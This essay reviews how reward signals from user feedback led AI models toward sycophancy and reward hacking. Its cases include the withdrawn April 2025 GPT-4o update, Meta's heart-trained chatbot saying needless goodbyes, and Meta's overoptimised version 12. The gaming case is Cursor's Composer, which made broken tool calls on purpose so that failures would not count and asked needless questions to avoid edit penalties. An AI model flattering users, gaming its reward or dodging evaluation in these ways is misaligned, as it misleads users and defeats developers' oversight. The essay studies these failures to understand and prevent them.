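The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known failure of this kind of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the company scores each response with a mixture of reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves.

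The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran the combined model through offline evaluations, which are automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. So did the results of an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses and how much they used the product. Some of the expert testers on staff who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, mostly in tone and style. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy,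 although OpenAI had published guidelines instructing its models to avoid it.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back a model with good scores. It launched the model, citing positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the same decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, then tried those on users. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back the next day. But the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate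 whatever the user said.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, the company had a warning before the launch and gave it less weight than the quantitative results.

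The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was giving them unearned praise. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The old system prompt may have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker who said he had extracted it told followers that it instructed the model to match the user's "vibe".

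### How much the thumbs signal explains

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic, and it dated from late March, before the company added the thumbs signal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the last couple of updates had the problem. OpenAI still kept GG as the default, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The thumbs signal probably strengthened a tendency that earlier training had already produced.

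Lambert infers from OpenAI's description that the company trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to overoptimise. But if training had merely exploited errors in the reward model, real users should have liked the result less than the reward model's scores suggested, and perhaps less than the old version. In the A/B test, they seemed to like it more than the old version. Training apparently did raise users' approval, and the mistake was to treat that approval as evidence that the model was serving them well.

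That also explains why the A/B test was a poor safeguard. It counted the same thumbs ratings that the training had rewarded, so a good result mainly confirmed that the training had raised them. The test included other signals, such as return visits, but flattery can raise those too. An average also gives every reaction the same weight. Ten people who enjoy a slightly warmer reply outweigh one person who realises that the model has endorsed a terrible plan, and someone who likes having the plan endorsed raises the score.

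The update failed in public because people could describe what was wrong with it. In a complaint, a user can explain the fault and include the conversation, while a thumbs down records only that the user was displeased. OpenAI had also received a warning in March, when Altman and other leaders got a stream of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These users were extremely satisfied, but what they wrote worried the company.

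OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or personality issues, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try new models early and give direct feedback. One correct warning from expert testers isn't enough to establish how often their impressions are right, but the commitment to act on qualitative signals at least gives those impressions a formal place in launch decisions.

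### Training on hearts

OpenAI published no figures for the thumbs signal. Meta has published far more about a similar experiment with its Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a response to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a Love reaction in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, and they trained a model to earn more of them.

A heart belongs to a single response, so there is no losing response to compare it with, as there is in preference data. Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the probability $p$ that a response would receive a heart. For each example, training reduces

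$$-\big[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $s$ is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise. Only about 0.1% of responses receive one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their training data of a million examples. The other 900,000 examples all counted as negative. Someone who got a correct answer and closed the app therefore supplied the same label as someone who found the answer useless.

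The missing comparisons mattered little. In a separate test on an existing preference dataset, accuracy fell by about 3% when the researchers discarded one response from each pair and trained on the rest.

The reward model worked very well as a measure. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at .95 with the changes in hearts Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users. The researchers recommend using the score to stop releases that users would like less, alongside checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

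They then made it a target by training three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three, varied the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to one of the versions.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
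| Unsafe responses to prompts designed to elicit them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 responses to 128. Han and colleagues put the 95% interval for the larger gain at about 19% to 37%, and for the smaller one at about 1% to 19%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one user can give several hearts. After a correction, the larger gain would very likely still be distinguishable from zero, but the smaller one might not.

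The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the version with the moderate weight and by 16% in the other. These percentages mean little by themselves, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. If the scores are on their original scale, a drop of 0.25 means, by the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators judging helpfulness would choose the untrained version's response over the new one about 56% of the time.

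### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, and the model trained most strongly to earn hearts began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. It answered one user's gibberish with a string of farewells. The reward model also gave a high score to a response that answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

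However, the farewells account for very little of the increase in hearts. The share of responses containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If the new farewells received hearts at twice the average rate, as the old ones did, they would have increased the total by about 2%, and unnecessary goodbyes probably received fewer than that. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, most likely the more cheerful and effusive tone that Han and colleagues also noticed. The gains were largest in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

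The goodbyes stood out because they were absurd. It is much harder to tell whether the change of tone is an improvement or a subtler form of reward hacking, and we can't determine this from heart reactions. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so it could have rewarded comforting responses equally whether or not they were true. It also tended to penalise justified refusals, which users seldom like. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

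The researchers had chosen hearts partly because users who gave them tended to stay. A 10-point higher rate of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. But the experiment raised the overall rate by only 0.028 points. If the first-day rate is also a share of responses, that increase would predict only about 0.02% higher odds, even assuming that hearts cause people to stay. A signal that identifies contented users may therefore not be worth trying to increase.

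Han and colleagues found these changes by using a program that classifies tone and by reading responses themselves. They say these methods don't scale and could miss subtler changes. To address the goodbyes, they suggest counting a heart only when the response also has a high helpfulness score, so that the model could say "bye" to someone who is leaving but would get no reward for saying it to everyone else.

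### Four biases in users' reactions

A second Meta team reached a more discouraging conclusion about the same kinds of data. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried predicting several user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user carried on talking within ten minutes. They decided that the resulting reward models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

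- Users often give no thumbs up to a clarifying question and save it for the answer that follows, so the reward model favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the reward model favours flattery and farewells.
- Some activities attract a higher proportion of positive reactions than others. The reward model can therefore predict a reaction by recognising, say, romantic role play, without assessing the response.
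- A user who was already happy or annoyed tends to stay that way, so the reward model gives too much weight to the mood of earlier messages.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for the size of these biases, but Han and colleagues' results fit the first two closely. The biases also affect training differently. A preference for farewells makes the model produce more of them. A reward model that only recognised the activity or the user's mood would give every response to a given message the same score, so the model being trained would learn nothing from it. In practice, a response can also change the subject or the mood, so the model might learn to steer people towards conversations that attract thumbs-up ratings.

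Nie and colleagues kept two of the signals, thumbs up and whether the user continued, for the more limited purpose of helping to rank candidate responses. Their system generates several responses to a message, and the team uses the ranking to select examples for the next round of training. This still selects for what users react to, but only among responses the model already produces. Their main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies, because the team could control the quality of that data.

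### Version 12

Using annotators didn't protect the project from overoptimisation. Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's response above the old one's. They then compared the versions on real users for a week. They measured success by engagement. "Breadth" is how regularly people used the characters, and "depth" is how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the version before.

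Version 12 was the exception. Its win rate on conversations from users was 70.7%, well above the 50% to 65% of the successful versions, but breadth then rose by a negligible 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Its win rate of only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers had been a warning. The new version had learned to produce responses that one reward model scored too highly, and it also used far more emoji.

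The team now keeps win rates below 65% and considers 60% ideal. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement rose again. The evidence for the exact figure is weak, since the limit is based on one failure and no version had a win rate between 65% and 70.7%. The team also changed its annotation guidelines and data after version 12, which may have helped as much as the limit did.

The limit lets the team collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model between steps. Keeping each step small can't be enough on its own, because the steps add up. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two successive versions each beat their predecessor 60% of the time, the second would beat the original 69% of the time, almost as large a gain as version 12 made in one step. Retraining matters because the reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to November 2024 correctly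 predicted 54.6% of annotators' choices in the next batch of live conversations, little better than chance. Adding that batch to the training data raised the figure to 66.9%.

A model can also pick up a habit that the reward doesn't favour. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so that emoji couldn't raise the score. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team had to clean those up as well.

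### How a coding model avoided failure

Heart and thumb ratings record how a person felt. A programming tool can collect something closer to a result, such as whether the programmer kept the code. Cursor, which makes the code editor that most developers in METR's 2025 trial used, trains its coding model Composer on signals of this kind. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company deploys a version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, runs automated tests to catch regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

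In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the method increased the persistence of the model's edits in the code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut waiting time by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give margins of error or starting rates, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge, but the first two changes are in the direction programmers would want.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad score. One involved the tool calls it makes to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples.

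The other method was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify. Composer learned to do this because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores −1 and a question scores 0. If the model has a 40% chance of getting an edit right, editing scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking is better, however clear the request was and however many questions the model has already asked. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

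Meta's chatbot learned to ask fewer questions because users seldom react to a question with a heart. Cursor's model, Composer, learned to ask more because asking a question helped it avoid a penalty. Neither change reflected how much clarification users needed.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely, because the model can exploit every step between the user's action and the final reward, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and won't tolerate cheating. Each attempted hack becomes a bug report that Cursor can use to fix its training.

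Live user feedback does rule out a class of tricks that work against a fixed test. In METR's graphics-chip task, o3 was able to steal the answer because the evaluator had already computed and stored it. A programmer who asks for a new feature has no hidden answer for the model to find, and no two programmers ask for quite the same thing.

But Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model, and that condition is hard to meet. The cases so far show who or what exposed the problem.

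| Product | What the developer rewarded | What the model learned | How the developer noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs up, among other signals | Flattery and validation | Public complaints, after a warning from testers |
| Meta AI | Hearts, helpfulness and safety | A warmer tone and needless goodbyes | Researchers read the responses |
| Meta's characters, version 12 | Annotators' choice of the more engaging reply | Replies that a reward model overrated | Engagement fell in the A/B test |
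| Composer, tool calls | Completed work, with invalid calls left out | Broken calls on difficult tasks | Cursor doesn't say |
| Composer, editing | Good edits | Questions instead of risky edits | Monitoring of how often it edited |

Version 12 supports Cursor's argument best. Its target came from annotators' preferences, and real users' behaviour revealed that the model had drifted away from that target. In the Meta AI experiment, real users' behaviour was the target, and it gave no warning because hearts went up as intended. Live feedback is therefore a good check on a reward only when the reward wasn't built from that same feedback.

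Composer's broken tool calls show another limit. A user whose request failed would certainly have noticed, but Cursor was throwing those examples away, so the user's annoyance never affected the reward. A count of edits, which is an automated metric, revealed the editing problem.

Live training also leaves users little time to notice a fault. Composer receives its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw found months later can't lower that edit's reward. Cursor expects agents working on longer tasks to receive less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished piece of work. That should help only with faults that are visible in the finished work.

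### When the reward is watch time

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses a model called OneRec to choose which videos people see. The first version learned from a reward model. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) argues that rewards based on users' own behaviour can avoid reward hacking, or at least reduce the risk.

The reward is based on how long someone watches. Long videos get more time, so the system compares each viewing with the same person's history of videos of similar length. If you have watched 20 videos of about a minute and watched this one for longer than 17 of them, this viewing scores 85%. Viewings in the top quarter of a batch count as positive, anything the user marks with "dislike" counts as negative, and the system ignores the rest.

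Training a recommender directly on live user feedback involves no reward model, so the recommender can't exploit a reward model's errors. It can still exploit the difference between watching a video and being glad to have watched it, which is where the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues found engagement to be least reliable.

The OneRec Team compared the two kinds of reward in A/B tests. The table gives the results for Kuaishou's main app, relative to the first version of OneRec.

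| Change in | Reward model | Users' watch time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% |

Training on watch time did slightly better on time spent in the app and much worse on likes, comments and forwards. The team's explanation is that each method improved what it rewarded, since the reward model combined several objectives. That is reasonable, and it means the comparison doesn't test resistance to reward hacking. Every row measures engagement, and the team treats time in the app as the most important measure. To detect hacking, the team would have needed to measure what engagement is supposed to stand for, such as whether viewers thought their time was well spent.

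Another of the team's results suggests why such a measure matters. When the finished system handled all the traffic in a small test group, likes, comments and forwards rose sharply, but views of "cold-start" videos, new ones with no record of success, fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in a lighter version. This test also included a redesigned model, so the reward may not be responsible. Still, viewers can't give feedback on new videos that the system never shows them. If newcomers stop getting an audience, the choice of videos may get worse for everyone long after the week in which the test measured time in the app.

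Chatbot companies watch similar figures. Before the HH episode, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. But a high rate of return can still include many people whom the product isn't helping.

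### OpenAI after the rollback

OpenAI later faced pressure both to make ChatGPT safer and to keep it appealing to users. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, and it was less likely to validate whatever users said. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. By October the company was preparing to let people choose friendlier personalities. The head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

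The company retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from its admirers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's count, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a figure of 800 million weekly users for 2025, so that would be about 800,000 people, a tiny minority but enough to produce many complaints. The loudest users wanted a sycophantic model kept this time, whereas the loudest in April 2025 had wanted one withdrawn. Complaints helped identify what was wrong with HH, but their volume is a poor guide to how many people agree.

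In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing.

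This is good evidence that OpenAI will now stop a major release because of how a model behaves, as it promised after the rollback. It is weaker evidence about the hardest part of the promise, because Astra failed formal tests, whereas HH had passed its tests and pleased the people who tried it. The only evidence against HH was that some experienced testers thought it felt wrong.

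## Whether users notice sycophancy and dislike it

People who tried the April 2025 version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it, but within days of its release the public was complaining about its unearned praise. Either reaction could be typical. If most users recognise sycophancy and mark it down, satisfaction ratings will discourage it.

Sycophancy lowers the average satisfaction rating only if enough users notice it, mind it, and give a lower rating because of it. Suppose flattery raises a user's rating by half a point if they miss it and lowers it by a full point if they spot it. The average then falls once more than a third of users spot it. But if the users who spot it mostly enjoy it anyway, the average won't fall, however many of them there are.

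### What counts as sycophancy

A response is sycophantic when it agrees with or praises the user even though the evidence available to the assistant calls for correction or qualification. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines sycophancy as unjustified agreement or endorsement, which separates it from emotional support. Neither definition depends on motive. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) explains that sycophancy among people is a deliberate strategy for winning favour, but a model can be sycophantic simply because its training rewarded agreement.

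Warmth is hardest to tell apart from sycophancy when someone is in pain. Suppose a woman writes that she waited two days before taking her father to hospital, that he died, and that she thinks she did something wrong. An assistant that replies "You were frightened, and you loved him" is being warm without claiming anything doubtful. "The delay made no difference" is a medical claim, and it is sycophantic if the assistant has no grounds for it. It also contradicts what she said, so a test that only checks for agreement with the user's statements would miss it.

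Politeness becomes a problem when it changes what a person learns from criticism as well as how the criticism sounds. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether his first novel is ready to send to literary agents. The assistant judges that it needs rewriting, but replies that the draft has real energy and the middle chapters might benefit from another look. Every word of that may be true, but if he could reasonably conclude that the book is ready, the assistant has withheld the correction he asked for.

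A model can agree with a correct user for a bad reason. Suppose a student tells an assistant that its answer is wrong, without explaining why, and the assistant gives in. If the student is right, the new answer is correct and the response isn't sycophantic, but the assistant might have given in just as readily to a mistaken student. The student sees only that the assistant listened, whereas researchers can test how it treats mistaken users by also objecting to correct answers. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes a study of "regressive" sycophancy, in which the chatbot conforms to a user's incorrect belief.

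Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise researchers for leaving out people's perceptions. The word "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win human approval, yet none of the measures they reviewed records how people perceive the responses. Most test whether a model changes its answer when the prompt mentions the user's identity, includes the question "Are you sure?" or contains a misleading hint. They would call the result "agreeableness bias" unless someone has asked users about it. They are right about the gap in the evidence, but if sycophancy meant only what users perceive as flattery, users would notice all of it by definition.

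### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both how often models are sycophantic and how people react to it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. This is harder for a user to detect than a wrong date, because there is no answer to look up.

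The researchers first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with people. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In one case reported by WYSU (2026), someone had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. The community said to take it home, but a typical model reply called it perfectly reasonable to leave it on the branches of a tree. The last set contained 6,560 statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

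The headline result is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. The 49% appears to mean percentage points, since it is the average of the three gaps (48, 51 and 47) and a relative increase can't be calculated from the Reddit baseline of zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests.

However, the percentages cover only replies that explicitly took a side. The median model did so for about 1,430 of the harmful statements, which suggests that it explicitly endorsed around a tenth of all 6,560. Many of the other replies may have endorsed the action implicitly, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the paper's preprint that the findings held when they counted these too. Some disagreement with the Reddit baseline is also inevitable, because even a fair-minded person wouldn't side with the majority on all 2,000 posts, but a rate of 51% still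 seems far too high for that to explain.

### What agreement did to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where the Reddit community had blamed the person asking, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse users' actions or not to, and the agreeable version did so about as often as commercial models do.

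The table shows how much higher or lower the agreeable group's answers were on seven-point scales.

| Effect of agreement on | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI adviser (801) | Real conflict (800) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
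| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one. People also trusted the agreeable adviser more. A developer comparing the two versions by any of these ratings would have picked the agreeable one, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

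Many participants didn't seem to recognise the sycophancy. They often described agreeable models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the more objective they thought a model was, the more its agreement affected them. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

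Tone made little difference to the influence either. A machine-like reply that endorsed the user's actions affected judgement about as much as a friendly one. Warmth may have made people a little more suspicious, though. Agreement added much less to their trust in the adviser's integrity when the reply was friendly and human-like. This difference was about as large as the gain itself, but only just statistically significant.

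The experiments have two weaknesses. Nobody established who was to blame in the real conflicts, so some of the agreement may have been warranted. Cheng and colleagues also compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, so part of the gap may exist because the disapproving chatbot made people reconsider, rather than because the agreeable one made them complacent. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

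### Enjoying the conversation and learning from it

Hall and Hart (*Computers in Human Behavior*, October 2026) added an ordinary chatbot to the comparison. According to Lee (2026) on the Korean blog Prism Agenda, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its usual behaviour.

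People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts further, which Hall and Hart take as a sign of deeper engagement with the problem. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

A developer who asked users whether they enjoyed the conversation would therefore have chosen the validating chatbot, and one who asked whether they learned anything would have chosen the challenging one. The second question is probably better for a product that gives advice, but the answers don't show which chatbot helped more. People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write at length because they are defending themselves. Hall and Hart studied one conversation per person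 and didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision.

The result for the ordinary chatbot is relevant to whether users notice sycophancy, because people judge whether an adviser is unusually agreeable partly by what they are used to. If the chatbot they use every day already validates them, another that does the same will seem normal.

### Three weeks of agreement

Users may need more than one conversation to get tired of agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in one of its five studies, which together involved 3,075 people. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering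 something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical support could do harm.

All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. Ordinary models tend to agree with users, so the researchers made the neutral chatbot by having a second pass of the model remove validating language from its replies. Cheng's experiments lacked this comparison.

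Participants consistently found the agreeable chatbot more helpful and more understanding than the other two. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family.

The downside appeared in answers to a separate question, where people with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference was small, and the agreeable group spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between the three chatbots. In their separate experiment on 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with the agreeable chatbot than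 after a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured something slightly different from blame, but the result supports the suspicion that some of their effect came from the disapproving chatbot.

At the end of the three weeks, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them. Their ratings matched the chatbot's instructions, so they could tell when it was validating them. Cheng's participants, however, called such chatbots objective. These findings are compatible if people notice the agreement but assume they deserve it. Users can notice agreement without any special knowledge, but they have to suspect that they are wrong to recognise that it is unwarranted, and people who already suspect this have less need of correction.

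### Choosing between chatbots

In another of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and chose which one they would most like to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

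Someone who wants to be understood after a bad day can reasonably choose the chatbot that makes them feel most understood, but a developer shouldn't treat that choice as evidence that the chatbot gives better advice. More than 45% of participants preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot, and a product with a single personality chosen by majority preference wouldn't give them one.

Anderson and colleagues propose offering users an optional mode built for their long-term well-being, and letting them choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks with them and one that challenges them. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that such choices will be enough, because most of their participants still chose an agreeable assistant after trying the alternatives. The disagreement is partly about timing. Neither group tested whether people who choose a challenging assistant when planning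 their week would want the agreeable one back in the middle of an argument.

### Telling users about it

If the only problem is that users don't notice sycophancy, a warning should help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first identified the chatbot as an AI, the second warned that it might validate them even when they were wrong, and the third gave the same warning and added one about harm to relationships and well-being.

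Telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered trust, perceived objectivity and the wish to use the chatbot again, by at most 0.18 standard deviations. The simpler warning lowered the wish to return by 0.15 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly picked person who saw no label would be keener to return than a randomly picked person who saw the warning in about 54% of such pairs. Neither warning changed how understood and cared for people felt.

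The researchers also found no reliable change in whether people thought they were right or intended to make amends, and concluded that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. The change in perception is well supported, but the lack of effect on influence is less certain. The warnings' estimated effects on feeling right (0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations) were not much smaller than some of the effects on trust (0.11). The team had decided in advance to treat an effect as negligible only if the confidence interval ruled out a benefit of 0.15, and the intervals for feeling right extended to about 0.2, so the warnings may have helped slightly.

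For a developer, the small effect on ratings is the more important result. A banner described the sycophancy to these participants for the whole conversation, yet the chatbot kept most of its appeal. Some people notice sycophancy without a banner and still enjoy it. A user quoted by Caddy (2026), in *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, called the praise sycophantic but said it "gives me dopamine hits".

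### Users who complain

Some users strongly dislike sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy because many people who complain of flattery never use that term.

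Users most easily spotted stock praise, such as an answer that opened by calling an ordinary question "beautiful". Some users tested chatbots for sycophancy. One start-up founder proposed ideas with deliberately weak business logic, and ChatGPT supported every one. Others reworded a question to see whether the answer changed, or compared the answer with another chatbot's. All of these tests take effort, and the first worked only because the founder already knew the ideas were bad.

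Users can also be wrong when they compare versions. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and said that versions after May became too agreeable. But OpenAI withdrew an April version for sycophancy, so the user had the change backwards unless they meant the version that replaced it.

Users who noticed the sycophancy reacted in different ways. Some wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning. Others learned to skip the compliments, switched to a competitor, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed, and that user lost all motivation on realising that the praise was worthless.

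Many others defended it. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% expressed negative ones. The near tie means little, because the figures come from counting emotional words and people who post on such a forum aren't typical users. But the supporters' reasons are worth taking seriously. People dealing with trauma or isolation said the validation helped them, and one mental health practitioner argued that acknowledging someone's courage in seeking support is good practice. That may well be right, and under the definition above such a reply is supportive rather than sycophantic if the praise is deserved. Users don't always draw this distinction, so complaints about "sycophancy" and requests for more warmth can both be justified.

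Noshin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, described in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* Sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found so much agreement insincere. This fits the hint in Cheng's data that warmth makes people suspicious. It could also help explain why people mocked GPT-4o's effusive praise. A developer who removed the gushing language might satisfy the critics while leaving the unwarranted agreement in place.

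### Ratings before and after acting on the advice

The experiments asked people for their opinions before they could see the results of the advice. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues examined real use of Anthropic's Claude, including conversations in which the user had apparently already acted. They used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that the assistant might be distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, which they call disempowerment. This covers more than sycophancy, but one of the patterns they found was enthusiastic validation of users' false beliefs. Severe disempowerment appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and was more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

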